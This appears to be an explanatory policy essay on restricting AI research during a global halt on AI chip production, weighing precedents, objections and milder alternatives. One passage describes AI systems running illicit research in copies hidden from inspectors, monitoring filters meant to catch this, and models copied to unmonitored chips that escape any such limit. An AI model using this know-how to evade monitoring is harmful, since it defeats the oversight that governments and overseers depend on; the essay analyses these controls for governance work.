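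The pause on recombinant DNA research held better. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers broadly complied. The following year, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed on guidelines that let most of the work resume with safety precautions but still prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

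Biologists had to give up only a narrow set of experiments, most of them for less than a year, and little money was at stake. Under research limits that accompanied a long halt in chip production, AI researchers would have to give up the main work of their field for a decade or more. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* concludes that a voluntary ban would almost certainly not be enough, because AI companies can earn so much by continuing.

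### Objections to limits on research

A ban on publishing and teaching directly restricts speech. Governments that do not understand a technology may also, out of caution, forbid more of it than they need to. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that fear of military uses could lead to publication blackouts and travel restrictions on AI researchers. Scher accepts that officials could misuse the checks he describes for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

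Scher and colleagues reply that the rules can be narrow and that several countries would oversee them. They also argue that uncontrolled development would threaten freedom more than the rules would, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could hold unprecedented power. This argument about freedom will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Governments could reduce the conflict with free speech by banning experiments but not papers, though they would then have to let people publish results from the past or from countries outside the agreement.

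Research limits would also deprive society of useful work. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" but admit that the rules might have to be broad within AI. They also say their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover spellcheckers. Researchers could keep studying the safety of existing models, and might welcome the extra time. But they would have no new frontier models to study, and some would avoid legal projects that came close to what the rules forbid.

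Secret government programmes would be harder to police. Barnett points out that a country might refuse to let rivals inspect its classified research, just as it might refuse to open its military data centres. This would be a problem even if the country were obeying the limits, because its rivals would need proof. But few people can lead frontier research, so intelligence agencies might notice if several of them disappeared from public life. Small projects would be easier to hide, particularly those looking for a new approach to AI that needs few chips.

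Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Governments could discourage this by paying them to do other work, as the United States and its partners did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Export rules could make it illegal for those who left to share controlled methods. But a country that refused inspections could offer researchers both money and chips, and inspectors could not interview them there.

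The most serious objection is that AI systems could do the research. Nobody can question them about a past job or persuade them to emigrate, and a small group could run many copies in secret. Scher says that illicit research now needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough.

Governments could respond by monitoring what AI systems do. Companies already use automated filters to detect prohibited requests, and they could extend those filters to AI research. Monitoring machines also raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. For future models, Scher suggests an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. None of these measures would restrict a capable model that somebody had already copied to unmonitored chips.

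### Milder limits

Some of the people behind the MIRI draft once thought that restricting algorithms would help a moratorium on chip production but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025). A moratorium alone would achieve that delay only if the gap between today's AI and dangerous AI were very large, or if growth in algorithmic efficiency slowed sharply. At 3× a year, efficiency would rise about 3.5 billion-fold in 20 years. At 1.3× a year, the estimated long-run rate under a halt, it would rise about 190-fold.

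Governments could let companies continue their research but stop them from publishing it. They might review papers from large laboratories and hold back those that would help other developers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses a 2011 dispute over bird flu experiments as a precedent for restricting dangerous results. That case also shows how hard it is to withhold such results. An American advisory board first asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made the virus spread between mammals. It later changed its advice, and the journals published the work in full.

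Withholding AI research would slow developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier. A company could still use its own discoveries, while smaller developers would have to rediscover them or obtain them through leaks. Scher expects outsiders to be only several months behind even with good security, since many secrets are small ideas that an employee can remember. Secrecy would also concentrate power in the leading companies and make it harder for outside researchers to develop defences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests a compromise in which more researchers could use capable systems under supervision, without receiving the parts that would let them build their own.

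Limits on research would be easier to enforce if they applied only to large laboratories and exempted universities and hobbyists. Governments would then watch perhaps 5,000 people. Inspectors could work inside the laboratories full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and companies would register their research plans in advance. Barnett and colleagues think that governments already have the technology to track key researchers, but that defining prohibited research and monitoring it would take significant work.

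The drawback is that outsiders could keep inventing methods on small clusters. If inspectors also checked the methods used in every large training run, those inventions would have little effect at the frontier until somebody approved them. This would limit the use of new methods at scale while leaving researchers mostly free to look for them. Small developers could still use the methods themselves, so the limit would offer less protection as the compute needed for dangerous AI fell towards the amount they owned.
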